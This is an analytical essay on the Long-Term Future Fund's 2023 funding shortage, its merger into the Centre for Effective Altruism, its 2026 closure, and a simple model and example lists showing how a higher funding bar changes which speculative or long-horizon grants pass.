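The grants on hold for lack of money added to the delays. Eth thought the higher bar also slowed decisions, since managers were now choosing between better projects and had more to lose from a mistake. When EA Funds launched the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, it acknowledged that people who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job. An independent researcher without savings is more likely to give up than an established organisation, so a shortage can change who gets funded even if no applicant's score changes. The records would then contain a withdrawn application, or none at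 all, where a faster fund might have made a grant.

### From Effective Ventures to the Centre for Effective Altruism

In 2023 EA Funds raised its own money, hired its own staff and set its own strategy, but it was not a separate legal entity. Effective Ventures paid out its grants, and Effective Ventures' board could dismiss EA Funds' staff. Effective Ventures' lawyers reviewed Zhang's more important professional writing for EA Funds. In a comment under the chair advertisement, Zhang complained that EA Funds had most of the disadvantages of belonging to a large organisation and very few of the benefits, and called the past year of shared legal risk "quite frustrating".

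After settling with the FTX estate, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that it would move its projects out. In April 2025, Parikh and two leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism explained in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, would leave Effective Ventures and join the Centre, which had founded EA Funds in 2017 and run it until 2020. EA Funds was making grants in several countries with only two full-time employees, and the three thought it was more likely to survive inside a larger organisation than alone.

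The merger reversed some of the independence that Parikh had wanted in 2023. Parikh and the Centre's leaders acknowledged that grantmakers inside the Centre might favour its interests, and that projects competing with it might struggle more to get funding. Open Philanthropy no longer paid for EA Funds' grants, but it still covered operating costs and would probably keep doing so through its support for the Centre.

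The move also interrupted payments. Effective Ventures and the Centre stopped processing new grants in June and July 2025, and EA Funds told people who applied after 9 May to expect no payment until at least August. This pause would explain a dip in grants that summer even if donations had not fallen.

Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026. In an EA Funds update three months later, Watine admitted that some applicants had waited too long and concluded that each fund needed a full-time leader. The Animal Welfare Fund had appointed one and increased its fundraising from about $3 million to $10 million a year. Watine planned to hire a leader for the Long-Term Future Fund too, who would write a new strategy and probably rename the fund.

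### The closure

The managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing the Fund. EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund the same day. Parikh explained the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Parikh was speaking personally and warned that other managers might disagree with some of the reasons given.

The Fund did not close for lack of money, as it still had about $3.7 million. Many more funders were making small AI safety grants than in 2017. Other organisations now ran large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and employees of AI companies were expected to give away billions of dollars. Parikh and the other managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons.

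Parikh also doubted that more hours of evaluation would solve the field's main problem. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely understand any area deeply and find it hard to back good ideas that are overlooked or "low status". The Fund had tried to avoid this by using people who spent most of their week on the kind of work it supported.

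This is nearly the opposite of Watine's conclusion. If Parikh is right, full-time staff could make a fund faster and more reliable but also less able to recognise a good speculative project. Watine's evidence from the Animal Welfare Fund is mostly about money raised and organisations supported, and does not settle whether full-time staff choose unusual projects well. Parikh did not compare results either, and had helped write the 2023 advertisement for a full-time chair. Both can be right if running a fund and judging its applications call for different people.

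EA Funds did not pass the old name to the new team because Parikh saw the Fund's record as a product of particular people's judgement. A new name would show that the new team had yet to earn its own reputation. By the same reasoning, the Fund's choices before and after Bergal's departure depended on who was making them, so it is harder to attribute a change in them to income alone.

### Legal and reputational limits

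Parikh's last reason is directly relevant to unusual grants. Most of what the Fund supported was easy for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to handle, but many of the grants that most excited Parikh were not. Some were legally complicated because the money went to an individual or a for-profit company, or paid for work close to policy and advocacy. Others could have damaged the reputation of CEA or of effective altruism. These grants took up disproportionate time, and Parikh increasingly chose what to consider with "CEA's operational realities" in mind.

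Parikh described the disagreement as a matter of preference and did not accuse the Centre of being unreasonable. The Centre has other programmes to protect, while a grantmaker who cares mainly about a project's expected benefit may accept more legal trouble to fund it. But a grant that fits poorly with a rich funder's rules may not be made, even if it would easily meet the bar for funding.

This limits grants in a different way from a shortage of money, and the projects it affects are not always the speculative ones. A company that expects to test a safety product within six months may be legally awkward to fund even if its work is not especially uncertain or slow. A university theorist may need twenty years to produce anything useful but be simple to pay through the university. Independent theorists combine uncertain, slow work with the complications of paying an individual, so a fund that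 became more cautious about individual grants could lose some of its most speculative projects even if it was still just as willing to take risks on research.

Some version of this problem existed during the 2023 shortage, but there is no good evidence of how many grants it stopped. Parikh was describing the Centre, which EA Funds joined only in 2025. But Effective Ventures had carried out its own legal checks before then, and Parikh and the Centre's leaders expected the new checks to be similar. In September 2023, Habryka named grants with a high risk of bad publicity as one of the two kinds most likely to divide the managers.

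The timing of changes could help separate the effect of a lack of money from that of a legal limit. If lack of money was excluding speculative projects, grants to them should have recovered when the funding bar fell in early 2024. A legal limit would have remained, and would also have excluded quick, fairly safe projects that were difficult to pay. The Fund's acceptance rates could miss the legal limit's effect, because managers who know that a project will be troublesome may discourage the applicant or never look for similar projects.

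The new fund has the same legal parent. Parikh said that individuals, companies and policy work remain within its scope, and that the Centre was trying to make such grants easier to process.

### Where the remaining money went

The Fund's managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the balance, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and longtermist projects. The remaining quarter, about $900,000, went to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons expected about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund in its first round, which would leave roughly $800,000 of the managers' share for grants through the Fund's usual process.

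Lightcone Commons lets several funders share the cost of projects. Evaluators rank the projects they would support and say how much money each should receive before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can make their own rankings or assign money to evaluators they trust. If two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $2 million, the other has $8 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000. The first pays $20,000 and the second pays $80,000. If the second wants the project to receive $150,000, it pays the extra $50,000 alone.

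No funder can veto another's choice, so a project can go ahead with a single enthusiastic backer. Lightcone uses a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company for other payments, which should remove some of the difficulties Parikh described. Lightcone still has to obey the law and can refuse to process a grant.

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, argued in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that new philanthropists would otherwise rely on cautious, bureaucratic funds that miss small or strange opportunities. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so Mowshowitz had a financial interest in the platform's success, but his concern about caution matches Parikh's experience. Lightcone waived its fees on the Fund's contribution to avoid an apparent conflict of interest with Habryka. A reader of the closure announcement replied that fees were a smaller problem than the field's size, which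 meant many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Lightcone has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them.

Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. The Long-Term Future Fund had a broader remit, although most of its recent grants also concerned AI.

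EA Funds has kept hits-based giving as the new fund's rationale, but it also wants to create organisations in time to use a coming wave of donations. It cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter most. A fund with that aim can take large risks on new organisations, but it has less reason to wait decades for a theory. Lundin's team has promised its first quarterly report, with figures on response times, before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, has not yet evaluated the fund.

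## How a shortage could change which grants pass

The shortage could have changed the Fund's mix of grants in 2023 even if the managers, rules and applicants had stayed the same. With less money, the managers had to raise the funding bar, and a higher bar cuts some types of project by a larger proportion than others. The shortage also made money that arrived quickly especially valuable and left the Fund more dependent on small donors. Some of these pressures work against speculative grants and others favour them, and several affect long-horizon grants differently.

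### What a higher bar does to uncertain projects

It seems obvious that a funder with less money will drop its riskiest projects first. A simple model shows why that need not happen.

In this model, every project has a true value, on the same scale as the bar, that nobody can observe directly. Within one type of project, true values vary around an average with a standard deviation of t. (Standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average.) A manager who reads an application estimates the project's true value with a random error that has a standard deviation of s.

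A careful manager does not take the impression at face value. If managers often misjudge some type of project, an unusually good impression is probably partly luck, and the estimate should move back towards the average for that type. For bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is:

average + t²/(t² + s²) × (impression − average)

Impressions have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), because the variances of independent quantities add. Multiplying this by the fraction in the formula gives the standard deviation of the best estimates, t²/√(t² + s²). This standard deviation grows when projects really differ more and shrinks when managers make bigger errors.

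The numbers below are invented. Each type of project has an average value of 1.5, and the bar rises from 2.5 to 2.9, as the Fund's did in the summer of 2023.

| Type of project | t | s | Spread of best estimates | Pass at 2.5 | Pass at 2.9 | Fall in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 13.2% | 5.9% | 55% |
| Speculative, with a large upside | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 24.0% | 16.1% | 33% |
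| Speculative, but merely hard to judge | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 93% |

A hypothetical fund receives 1,000 safe applications and 1,000 speculative ones with a large upside. When its bar rises, it makes about 79 fewer speculative grants, but their share of all grants goes up from 65% to 73%. If the speculative applications are instead merely hard to judge, their share falls from 9% to less than 2%. The same shortage can raise or lower the speculative share of a fund's grants, depending on why its speculative projects are uncertain.

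For example, a manager's first impression of a project might be 4. The best estimate would then be 3.5 if the project is safe, 2.75 if it has a large upside, and 2.0 if it is merely hard to judge. To reach a bar of 2.5, the hard-to-judge project would need a first impression of 6.5, but the Fund's scale stopped at +5.

Many of the Fund's speculative grants probably had a large upside but were hard to judge. For example, Habryka recommended Kosoy's mathematical programme without finding anyone who could explain it straightforwardly. With t = 2 and s = 4, the two effects cancel out exactly, so such projects pass as often as the safe ones at both bars and the mix does not change.

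In the model, a project's time horizon matters mainly because it affects the manager's error. In September 2023 Zhang told rejected applicants that longtermism "by its very nature means worse feedback loops than normal", and that the managers were likely to keep making mistakes. Managers who fund theory may never find out which grants were useful, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. If errors stay larger for slow projects, a higher bar can exclude a disproportionate share of those projects, even though the managers are willing to wait for results.

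Zhang drew a similar distinction when comparing the Fund with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Variety among projects helps a funder only if it can pick out enough of the good ones. Zhang thought SFF's grants were somewhat high in variance, with some rather bad ones, but had seen little evidence of extra successes to make up for them.

The result holds fairly well when one of the invented numbers changes. If speculative projects with a large upside were worth only 0.5 on average, one point less than safe ones, their pass rate would fall from 7.9% to 4.5%. They would make up less of the mix, but the higher bar would still cut them by a smaller proportion than the safe projects.

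This result is much more sensitive to how managers treat their own doubts. If they score first impressions without pulling them back towards the average, 32.7% of the hard-to-judge projects pass at 2.5 and 26.6% at 2.9, while the pass rate for safe projects falls from 18.6% to 10.5%. Hard-to-judge projects then make up a larger share of those that pass when money is short, because their scores vary most and some managers mistake luck for quality. A fund with overconfident managers could become more speculative in a shortage and choose worse projects.

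The Long-Term Future Fund explained that its managers mostly scored an application's chance of reaching the bar, not its value, so nobody outside the Fund can tell which version is closer to what they did. Taken literally, this scoring method would penalise long shots. A project with a one-in-ten chance of being worth 50 points, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 5 but only a 10% chance of being worth more than the bar. The managers more likely meant the chance that an application would pass after further thought. In that case, scores near the bar come fairly close to the model's best estimates.

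### Averages and lone enthusiasts

The model has one manager per project. When several managers score an application, the Fund averages their scores, which creates a different problem because a higher bar means the managers who like the project least must score it higher for it to pass.

Scores of 5, 2 and 1 average 2.67, which passes at a threshold of 2.5 but fails at 2.9. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 pass at both. If one of three managers gives a project the maximum score of 5, the other two scores must total more than 2.5 for it to pass at the lower threshold and more than 3.7 at the higher one, an increase of almost half.

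The number of voters can also change the outcome. A project with scores of 5 and 1 averages 3.0 and passes a bar of 2.9. If a third manager reads the notes and also gives it 1, the average drops to 2.33 and the project fails even with a bar of 2.5. More managers tended to vote on applications near the bar, so a divisive project could fail because its close score drew another low vote.

Speculative grants often divided the Fund's managers, though disagreement was not limited to them. Asked which grants caused disagreement, Zhang named applications with both a high upside and a high downside. Sometimes one manager backed a research project as potentially world-saving while others thought it useless for that purpose. Eth had noticed more disagreement over grants with a less direct path to impact, such as some governance work, outreach and forecasting, than over technical AI research. Averaging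 the managers' scores would therefore disadvantage some fairly quick outreach projects as well as slow theoretical ones.

However, the managers leaned towards making a grant when one of them was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. Zhang and colleagues explained that they thought this was a better way to find "hits" than relying on a consensus in which everyone was content but nobody was thrilled. Zhang had argued for this approach in January 2021, about a year before joining the Fund. It also fits the managers' promise to donors to try to fund "weird things" that looked very valuable based on their own understanding of the problem.

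Their example was a grant of $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that had built, taken over or helped maintain about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. About $66,000 paid for a year of staff time, and the rest covered software and other expenses. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the Fund's high bar.

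Some of the managers worried that the organisation was taking on too many projects, and that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through its websites might be unimpressed. Habryka was not especially keen on any one project but supported the grant because he had heard of many people the organisation had helped in small ways. One member, for instance, helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles's videos. Habryka thought good infrastructure work often means helping many people in ways that are hard to show to outsiders.

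The managers voted on the grant, and it passed. The Fund did not publish the scores, but a project can pass even if two of three managers score it well below the bar. For example, scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3.0, which is above a bar of 2.9.

This case differs slightly from the habit Zhang described, because the two doubters were unconvinced, not merely neutral. The grant was also atypical. Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of the marginal one. But it shows that a divisive project could clear a high bar, and that the managers still called the habit their general policy in April 2024, after the worst of the shortage.

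The habit of backing projects that one manager strongly favors can conflict with the use of average scores. If two neutral managers score a project 0 and a third scores it 5, the average is only 1.67, below any bar the Fund used in this period. To help the project pass, the neutral managers would have to abstain or raise their own scores because their colleague was so keen. A team that responded to a shortage by following the average more strictly would lose its divisive projects, while a team that kept the habit would drop the projects that everyone quite likes, making its remaining grants more speculative.

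The scale also limited how strongly a manager could support an application. A manager who thought an application was worth a hundred times as much as a good ordinary one could give it at most a 5, only two points more than the 3 a colleague gave a solid project.

### The price of money now

Donations were unusually valuable to the Fund in late August 2023. In a thread under the EA Funds appeal, a donor, Aaron Bergman, asked whether $100 given immediately was worth $105 given a week or a month later. Parikh guessed that $100 now was about as useful as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after Open Philanthropy's match had ended, but described these numbers as mostly a gut impression.

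Another donor, Tyler Maule, found this implausible. An increase of 40% in three months is 160% a year, or 284% if it compounds. Maule wondered whether any recipient would prefer $10,000 immediately to $14,000 in three months, and why regular donors would not give earlier or take out a loan.

Eth replied that Maule was picturing the wrong choice, because the Fund would usually use extra money to fund more people rather than give the same people larger grants. On Parikh's figures, the next grant in August was about 40% more valuable per dollar than the next grant would be a few months later, when more donations had arrived. The Fund could therefore value earlier money that much more highly even if no single applicant did.

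Zhang was more hesitant overall but gave a more extreme answer for one scenario. If the Fund had waited until November to make an ordinary appeal, Zhang would have preferred an additional $10,000 in August to $20,000 in December. But the Fund had already made its appeal, and if donors responded, money in August would be less scarce.

Parikh's own figures also suggest a short emergency. With the match, a $100 donation in August gave the Fund $300, while $350 donated after the match ended would give it only $350. So Parikh was valuing $300 to the Fund in August about the same as $350 six months later, a premium of about 17%. The three-month comparison implies a premium of 40%, since the match would still have applied in late November. The two guesses are not very consistent, and neither supports a rate of 160% lasting a whole year.

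Donors also offered cheaper ways to cover the shortfall. Maule suggested borrowing $300,000 against the millions the Fund expected by the end of the year. He also offered to donate at once if the Fund would pass 120% of the sum to the Animal Welfare Fund in December. Zhang liked having the offer available but first wanted to see whether other donors would close the gap. Zhang said EA Funds could also borrow against firm promises at much less than the implied rate. The appeal itself had eased the shortage within two weeks.

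None of these figures measures a preference for earlier research results. Suppose two projects each need $50,000 today, and one would produce 10 units of benefit within a year while the other would produce 12 in a decade. Scarcer cash makes both grants harder to justify by the same proportion. The slower project is still the better grant unless the managers also decide that later benefits count for less. In this respect, putting a high price on cash is equivalent to raising the bar for grants, but expressed in dollars.

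Applying the cash rate to the research itself would give absurd results. At 160% a year, a ten-year delay would divide a project's value by about 14,000, and the Fund could never have justified paying for theory. A week later, Eth used a far lower rate to estimate how much money in 2028 would be as valuable as one more AI safety researcher starting immediately. Eth assumed a researcher costs $100,000 a year and discounted money at 10% annually, in line with long-run returns on shares. Funding the position forever would then cost $1 million up front, or about $1.6 million in 2028.

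Grantmakers may also want results soon because they believe very powerful AI is close. In the September discussion, Greg Colbourn argued that people could no longer rely on alignment research to produce results in time, and that most resources should go towards a global halt to the development of human-level AI. Eth, whose median estimate for such AI was about 15 years away, doubted that moving the early end of the forecast by a few years would change many decisions. But the release of GPT-4 had made AI feel more urgent to many people in the same year that the Fund ran short of money. If managers turned away from slow theory in 2023, they could have done so because of their forecasts rather than the shortfall.

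The shortage could still affect long-horizon research by favoring shorter commitments. Maule noticed that many of the grants the Fund wanted to make were stipends lasting 6 to 12 months, and asked why it could not pay half at once and decide on the rest three months later. On Parikh's figures, that would have been attractive, because paying $40,000 today and $40,000 in three months costs the equivalent of about $68,600 in today's money, 14% less than paying all $80,000 today.

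The Fund's higher standard for renewals already put slow projects at a disadvantage, and paying grants in short instalments would have made those projects face that standard more often. Short instalments would also have made it harder for anyone to turn down a permanent job. Eth saw "a whole host of problems" with the related idea of promising grantees larger payments later.

A shortage of cash also favours applicants who cannot wait, such as the SERI MATS participants. But an urgent application can be for slow research. A mathematician whose university post ends in October needs funding urgently, whether the work will take six months or twenty years.

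### Small donors and the $100,000 video game

When Open Philanthropy stopped giving a fixed amount, the Fund began to rely more on small donors who have little time to study its grants. Until the donation match reached its limit, a donor who withheld $1,000 cost the Fund $3,000. EA Funds expected to spend much more of its time on fundraising, and in 2024 the managers still expected individual donations to influence the bar for grants more than they had in 2022 and earlier.

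Donors who cannot assess a project in detail may look for results they can recognise, such as a published paper or a finished product. A fund that wants to keep these donors might then choose projects that outsiders can easily judge. It might still take risks, since a start-up can be easy to judge and still fail, but it would find it harder to support someone whose work only a few specialists understand.

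A dispute in June 2024 suggests what such donors might object to. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) pointed to a $100,000 grant the Fund had made to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off even when that would prevent it from achieving its goal. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since stopped developing.

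Nicolae compared the game's cost with that of saving 20 to 30 children's lives, and argued that donors expected an analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's. Nicolae also objected to grants for career changes and for independent researchers who had not yet published any papers. Requiring published papers would count heavily against long-horizon work.

The grant's primary evaluator (probably Habryka, judging from the details) called projects of this kind "extremely high variance" and would probably not make the grant again. The evaluator gave *Review of Past Grants* two reasons: the lack of good output, and the change in funding since mid-2022, when money was abundant and good opportunities were hard to find. Another manager put the grant below the Fund's current bar. These replies support the idea that a higher bar had made at least one type of speculative grant less likely. However, they are weaker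 evidence than they seem, because both managers already knew that the game had not appeared.

The managers also disagreed about whether a successful game would have been worth much. One pointed to *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days and explained the central ideas well. That manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The primary evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Two experienced grantmakers still reached opposite conclusions about the game seven years after its release, which is roughly what a large error term in the threshold model means.

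One commenter argued that a grant may gamble on whether a finished game changes anyone's mind, but should not gamble on whether the developer finishes it. Hits-based giving excuses a lack of impact much more easily than a failure to finish. A researcher who investigates an idea properly and finds nothing has still done what the grant paid for.

Complaints like Nicolae's probably did not influence the Fund during the shortage. In September 2023, nine months before the dispute, Zhang told donors that the managers were not adjusting grants to suit donors' preferences because they mostly did not know what those preferences were. Until shortly before then, the Fund had not offered to talk to its largest donors. Posting as Linch, Zhang considered this ignorance an advantage, since nobody could pressure managers to satisfy preferences they did not know.

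That protection was already weakening. In the same discussion, Zhang described plans to talk to some of the Fund's biggest past donors and to approach wealthy people who worried about AI but had never donated. These conversations would give managers some idea of what donors liked. By June 2024, the Fund had also heard a good deal about what some donors disliked.

The managers could know what donors disliked without changing their grants to suit them. When a commenter suggested that they count the bad publicity from odd-looking grants as a cost, one manager replied that they did not do this in their own grantmaking in the way the commenter proposed, and were very unlikely to in future. Zhang responded to Nicolae by asking how to explain the Fund's risks more clearly. For donors who wanted relatively rigorous work on catastrophic risks, Zhang suggested larger organisations such as the Nuclear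 Threat Initiative.

Clearer warnings could make the donor base more tolerant of speculation. EA Funds already told donors that high-risk grants had a low chance of success and that it wanted them to be comfortable with that. If cautious donors read the warning and give to GiveWell's charities instead, the remaining donors will be those who want to fund speculative grants. But some of them may still expect results within a year or two.

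The most concrete change to come out of the dispute was that the Fund would now try to tie payments for a grant like the game's to specific criteria, according to the manager who had judged the game to be below the current bar. The manager was already discussing such criteria with several applicants, and warned that agreeing on them could double the time needed to evaluate an application. A rule meant to hold speculative projects to account would be easiest to apply to those that produce results quickly, because a game developer can promise a playable prototype by a certain date, but someone working on a theory of rational agents cannot sensibly promise a theorem.

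## What the Fund said it would cut and keep

While the Fund was short of money, its managers told donors which projects they would give up first. They published lists of example grants in August 2023, November 2023 and November 2024, and answered donors' questions about neglected subjects and AI timelines in September 2023. These statements are evidence of what the managers intended, but they wrote most of them while asking for money, and the Fund's grant records are better evidence of what they did.

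### The August 2023 list

Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and grouped them by how large a budget the Fund would need to reach them. Parikh and Zhang picked applications from each group at random, and Zhang changed and merged the details to make 20 fictional grants. The Fund presented these in five tiers, for six-month budgets of $100,000, $1 million, $5 million, $7.5 million and $10 million. Each tier lists only the grants the Fund would add to those in the tiers before it. With $1.2 million, for example, it would have funded everything in the first two tiers and about $200,000 worth of the third.

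The boundary between the $5 million and $7.5 million tiers is probably more reliable than the one between $100,000 and $1 million. It falls at a score of 2.5, which was the bar for most of the period when managers scored these applications, and they scored most carefully near the bar. The boundary between $100,000 and $1 million is much higher in the ranking, where managers had little reason to separate the good from the excellent. The managers also admitted that the smallest budget was unrealistic. With only $100,000 for six months, many of them would probably have quit, and the rest would have concentrated on referring applicants to other funders.

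The $100,000 tier has one piece of independent research, a $55,000 stipend for a highly recommended theoretical computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways in which existing advanced models fail. The project might find nothing important, but any findings would come within about a year. The other two examples are safer. One pays $40,000 for four months of a senior contractor's time at a leading AI safety institution, and the other pays $4,000 for a biosecurity expert to spend three weeks with an established team.

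The $1 million tier includes two speculative projects. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning would receive $120,000 to develop a new approach to interpretability using language models. The approach could easily fail, but the researcher would probably know within a year or two. A former research manager would receive $32,000 to recover from a repetitive strain injury and explore independent research, possibly in digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. This grant is both speculative and long-horizon, because the person might never work on digital sentience and such work might take decades to affect anything. The tier also includes grants to a physics student moving into AI safety and a consultant advising a think tank on existential risk.

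The five examples at $5 million are more ordinary:

- nine months of work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000)
- a paper on how antitrust law affects cooperation between AI companies on safety ($2,500)
- a Spanish translation of a series of essays about AI and the future ($15,000)
- part-time training and research for a cybersecurity specialist ($50 an hour)
- a conference on biological risks for 10 to 20 materials engineers ($15,000).

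The list's only agent foundations project is in the $7.5 million tier. The Fund would pay $85,000 for a computer scientist to move into the field after an earlier grant for upskilling in machine learning safety had produced no substantial results. The same tier includes a project-management workshop, communications training for staff at longtermist organisations, and extra human evaluations for a study of language models. At the $10 million tier, the Fund would add two master's degrees, a junior engineer's research, and a trip to present a paper that the managers did not consider very important.

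On this list, a fund whose budget fell from $10 million to $5 million would mostly lose training and support services. Only one of the eight examples it would drop is speculative. The shortage in August 2023 threatened higher-ranked projects. The Fund's bar was then 2.9, between the $1 million and $5 million tiers, which put some of the projects in the $5 million tier at risk. None of the five examples in that tier is speculative or especially slow. This counts against the idea that the shortage mainly threatened long shots, although five examples are very few.

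### The topic or the applicant?

The applicants differ at least as much as their subjects, so the difference in subject is weak evidence that the managers liked research on current models and disliked agent foundations. The theoretical computer scientist came highly recommended, while the person moving into agent foundations had already had one grant and had little to show for it. The Fund warned that its short descriptions left out much of what managers knew about an applicant's ability and fit with the project, and that both strongly affected its decisions.

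Zhang also describes a typical borderline application mostly in terms of the person applying. The applicant is about to graduate, or has recently graduated, from a leading university. They might want 6 to 12 months for a project that excites their mentor but not the managers, or time to study which catastrophic risks matter most. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a little below 2.5. Zhang would have thought better of an applicant who showed more dedication, a stronger track record or signs of exceptional talent, and worse of one who showed evidence of dishonesty.

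Eth later used the same description when estimating the value of an additional researcher, and added that many such grants were valuable mainly because the person might turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. Even an ordinary career stipend is therefore something of a long shot. When the Fund raised its bar from 2.0 to 2.5, it gave up many small, speculative grants to individuals, whether or not it also gave up grants for speculative ideas.

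The managers differed in how much weight they gave to an applicant's past work and endorsements. In the September discussion, Zhang described projects that nobody on the team found convincing on their merits, but whose applicants had done useful work before or had endorsements from people who had. Such evidence probably matters most for work that is hard to follow, since a manager who cannot judge a theory has little else to go on. A theorist without good references could therefore fare worse than an equally good one who had them.

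Cost also affected the order. The computer scientist lived somewhere cheap and asked for $55,000 for the year, $30,000 less than the person moving into agent foundations. If the two projects had been equally promising, the computer scientist's would still have been the better use of money.

A grant's subject also appears to have mattered. Some managers and advisers would have rejected every biosecurity grant at the $100,000 budget, so even the $4,000 visit would have been controversial. The visit was short, cheap and fairly safe, so their objection would have been to biosecurity as an area.

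The other sign comes from the autumn of 2023, when the managers narrowly rejected a six-month, $50,000 project to apply theoretical ideas about agency to existing machine-learning models. The applicant had a fairly impressive record in theory and a very strong recommendation from an expert the managers respected, so a weak record can't explain the rejection. With slightly more money, the Fund might have approved the project. The agent foundations example in August probably ranked low because of its applicant's record, but a good record did not guarantee money for theory once the bar had risen.

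### The narrow rejections of November 2023

By November the managers had a clearer idea of their monthly budget. EA Funds published ten fictional examples of applications that the Fund had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Each was based on one to three real applications from about the previous three months, and together they represented some of the most promising rejections. A reader suggested also listing some grants just over the bar, to avoid discouraging applicants. Parikh replied that those grants looked much like the examples, because quality no longer fell sharply around the bar as it had in the past.

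Two of the ten were expensive theory projects that used Singular Learning Theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how a model learns when many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. One applicant wanted $100,000 for 16 months to finish a PhD. Part of the research was on how an AI system may learn a goal its trainers did not intend when they can see only some of what it does, because their feedback may then be consistent with several goals. The student had switched from the original PhD topic to alignment, and expected to publish two papers on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure forms during training.

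The other applicant wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research on the mathematics of what models tend to learn, whether an AI system would keep its values when it reflected on them, and formal accounts of corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it). The money would also have paid for computing and for living in an expensive area. The applicant had published several well-received posts. Both projects were speculative, and their main benefit would have come long after the grants ended, even if papers appeared sooner.

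The remaining eight were mostly quicker. They included research on building lie detectors for language models ($50,000), a report urging investors to press technology companies on AI safety ($30,000), and work on Australia's ability to withstand a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere ($25,000). Another was $10,000 for a British think-tank fellow, mostly to pay an immigration lawyer. The fellow already had informal job offers from the US government but needed a green card.

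The two theory projects account for $230,000 of the $467,000 that all ten examples would have cost. The other eight average about $30,000 each. The PhD was expensive mainly because it was long. It cost $6,250 a month, the same as the nuclear research and less than the six-month stipend for a software engineer changing careers, at about $8,300 a month. A funder that favours short commitments when cash is scarce might still choose the software engineer.

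A commenter asked whether the Fund ever offered applicants less money so that a project would meet its funding bar. Parikh said it did so fairly regularly, but that many applicants had other options and found a 20% cut unattractive. Parikh was also considering a four-month investigation into whether the Fund should keep making small grants or support bigger, established projects, which would take less work to assess per dollar. If the Fund had switched to bigger projects, it would have given up much of its early-stage work, as much because of a shortage of evaluators as a shortage of money.

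The list shows that the Fund would have paid for more theory if it had had more money. But it also shows this for lie detectors and immigration lawyers, so it cannot establish that the shortage hit theory harder than other work.

### The borderline cases of November 2024

A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more examples from the previous six months. Some were based on grants it had narrowly accepted and others on applications it had narrowly rejected, but the managers did not say which were which. A reader asked them to share the decisions, or at least explain why they had left them out.

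None of the nine is foundational theory. The largest would pay $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave, so the Fund was still considering long commitments. Others would pay for standards for screening synthetic DNA orders ($105,000), a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour in language models ($65,000) and the last four months of work on a book about international law and catastrophic AI risk ($25,000). An industry researcher would spend weekends trying to replace parts of a neural network with short programs that people can read ($6,000).

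Theory could be absent from the list of borderline cases for at least three reasons: theorists were easily clearing the funding bar, falling far short of it, or not applying. The list cannot show which, because it leaves out clear successes and clear failures.

The table covers all 39 examples. H, M and L stand for high, moderate and low uncertainty about whether the project would achieve its aim. The ratings exclude uncertainty about whether the catastrophe the project addresses will happen, because including it would make every grant for surviving a nuclear war a long shot. Career stipends are marked M because any one of them can easily fail, but the overall results of a large group are fairly predictable.

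| List and budget | Main benefit within about two years | Within several years, usually through a career or degree | After many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, $100,000 | Senior contractor (L); failures of current models (M); biosecurity visit (L) | None | None |
| August 2023, $1 million | Think-tank adviser (M); new interpretability method (H) | Physics student's move to AI safety (M) | Career break, possibly for digital sentience (H) |
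| August 2023, $5 million | Safety evaluations (M); antitrust paper (L); Spanish translation (L) | Cybersecurity training and research (M); biological risk conference (M) | None |
| August 2023, $7.5 million | Management workshop (L); communications training (L); human evaluations (L) | None | Agent foundations (H) |
| August 2023, $10 million | Conference travel (L) | Junior engineer (M); philosophy master's (M); security studies master's (M) | None |
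| November 2023, narrow rejections | Chess language model (M); nuclear resilience (M); investor report (M); lie detectors (M); learning social norms (M) | Software engineer's career change (M); policy work in Washington (M); green card (L) | PhD on reward learning (H); independent alignment theory (H) |
| November 2024, borderline | Deception research (M); DNA screening standards (M); law book (L); AI policy coalitions (M); goal-directedness benchmark (M); readable programs (M) | Biotechnology security doctorate (M); community-building in Southeast Asia (M); AI predictability PhD (M) | None |

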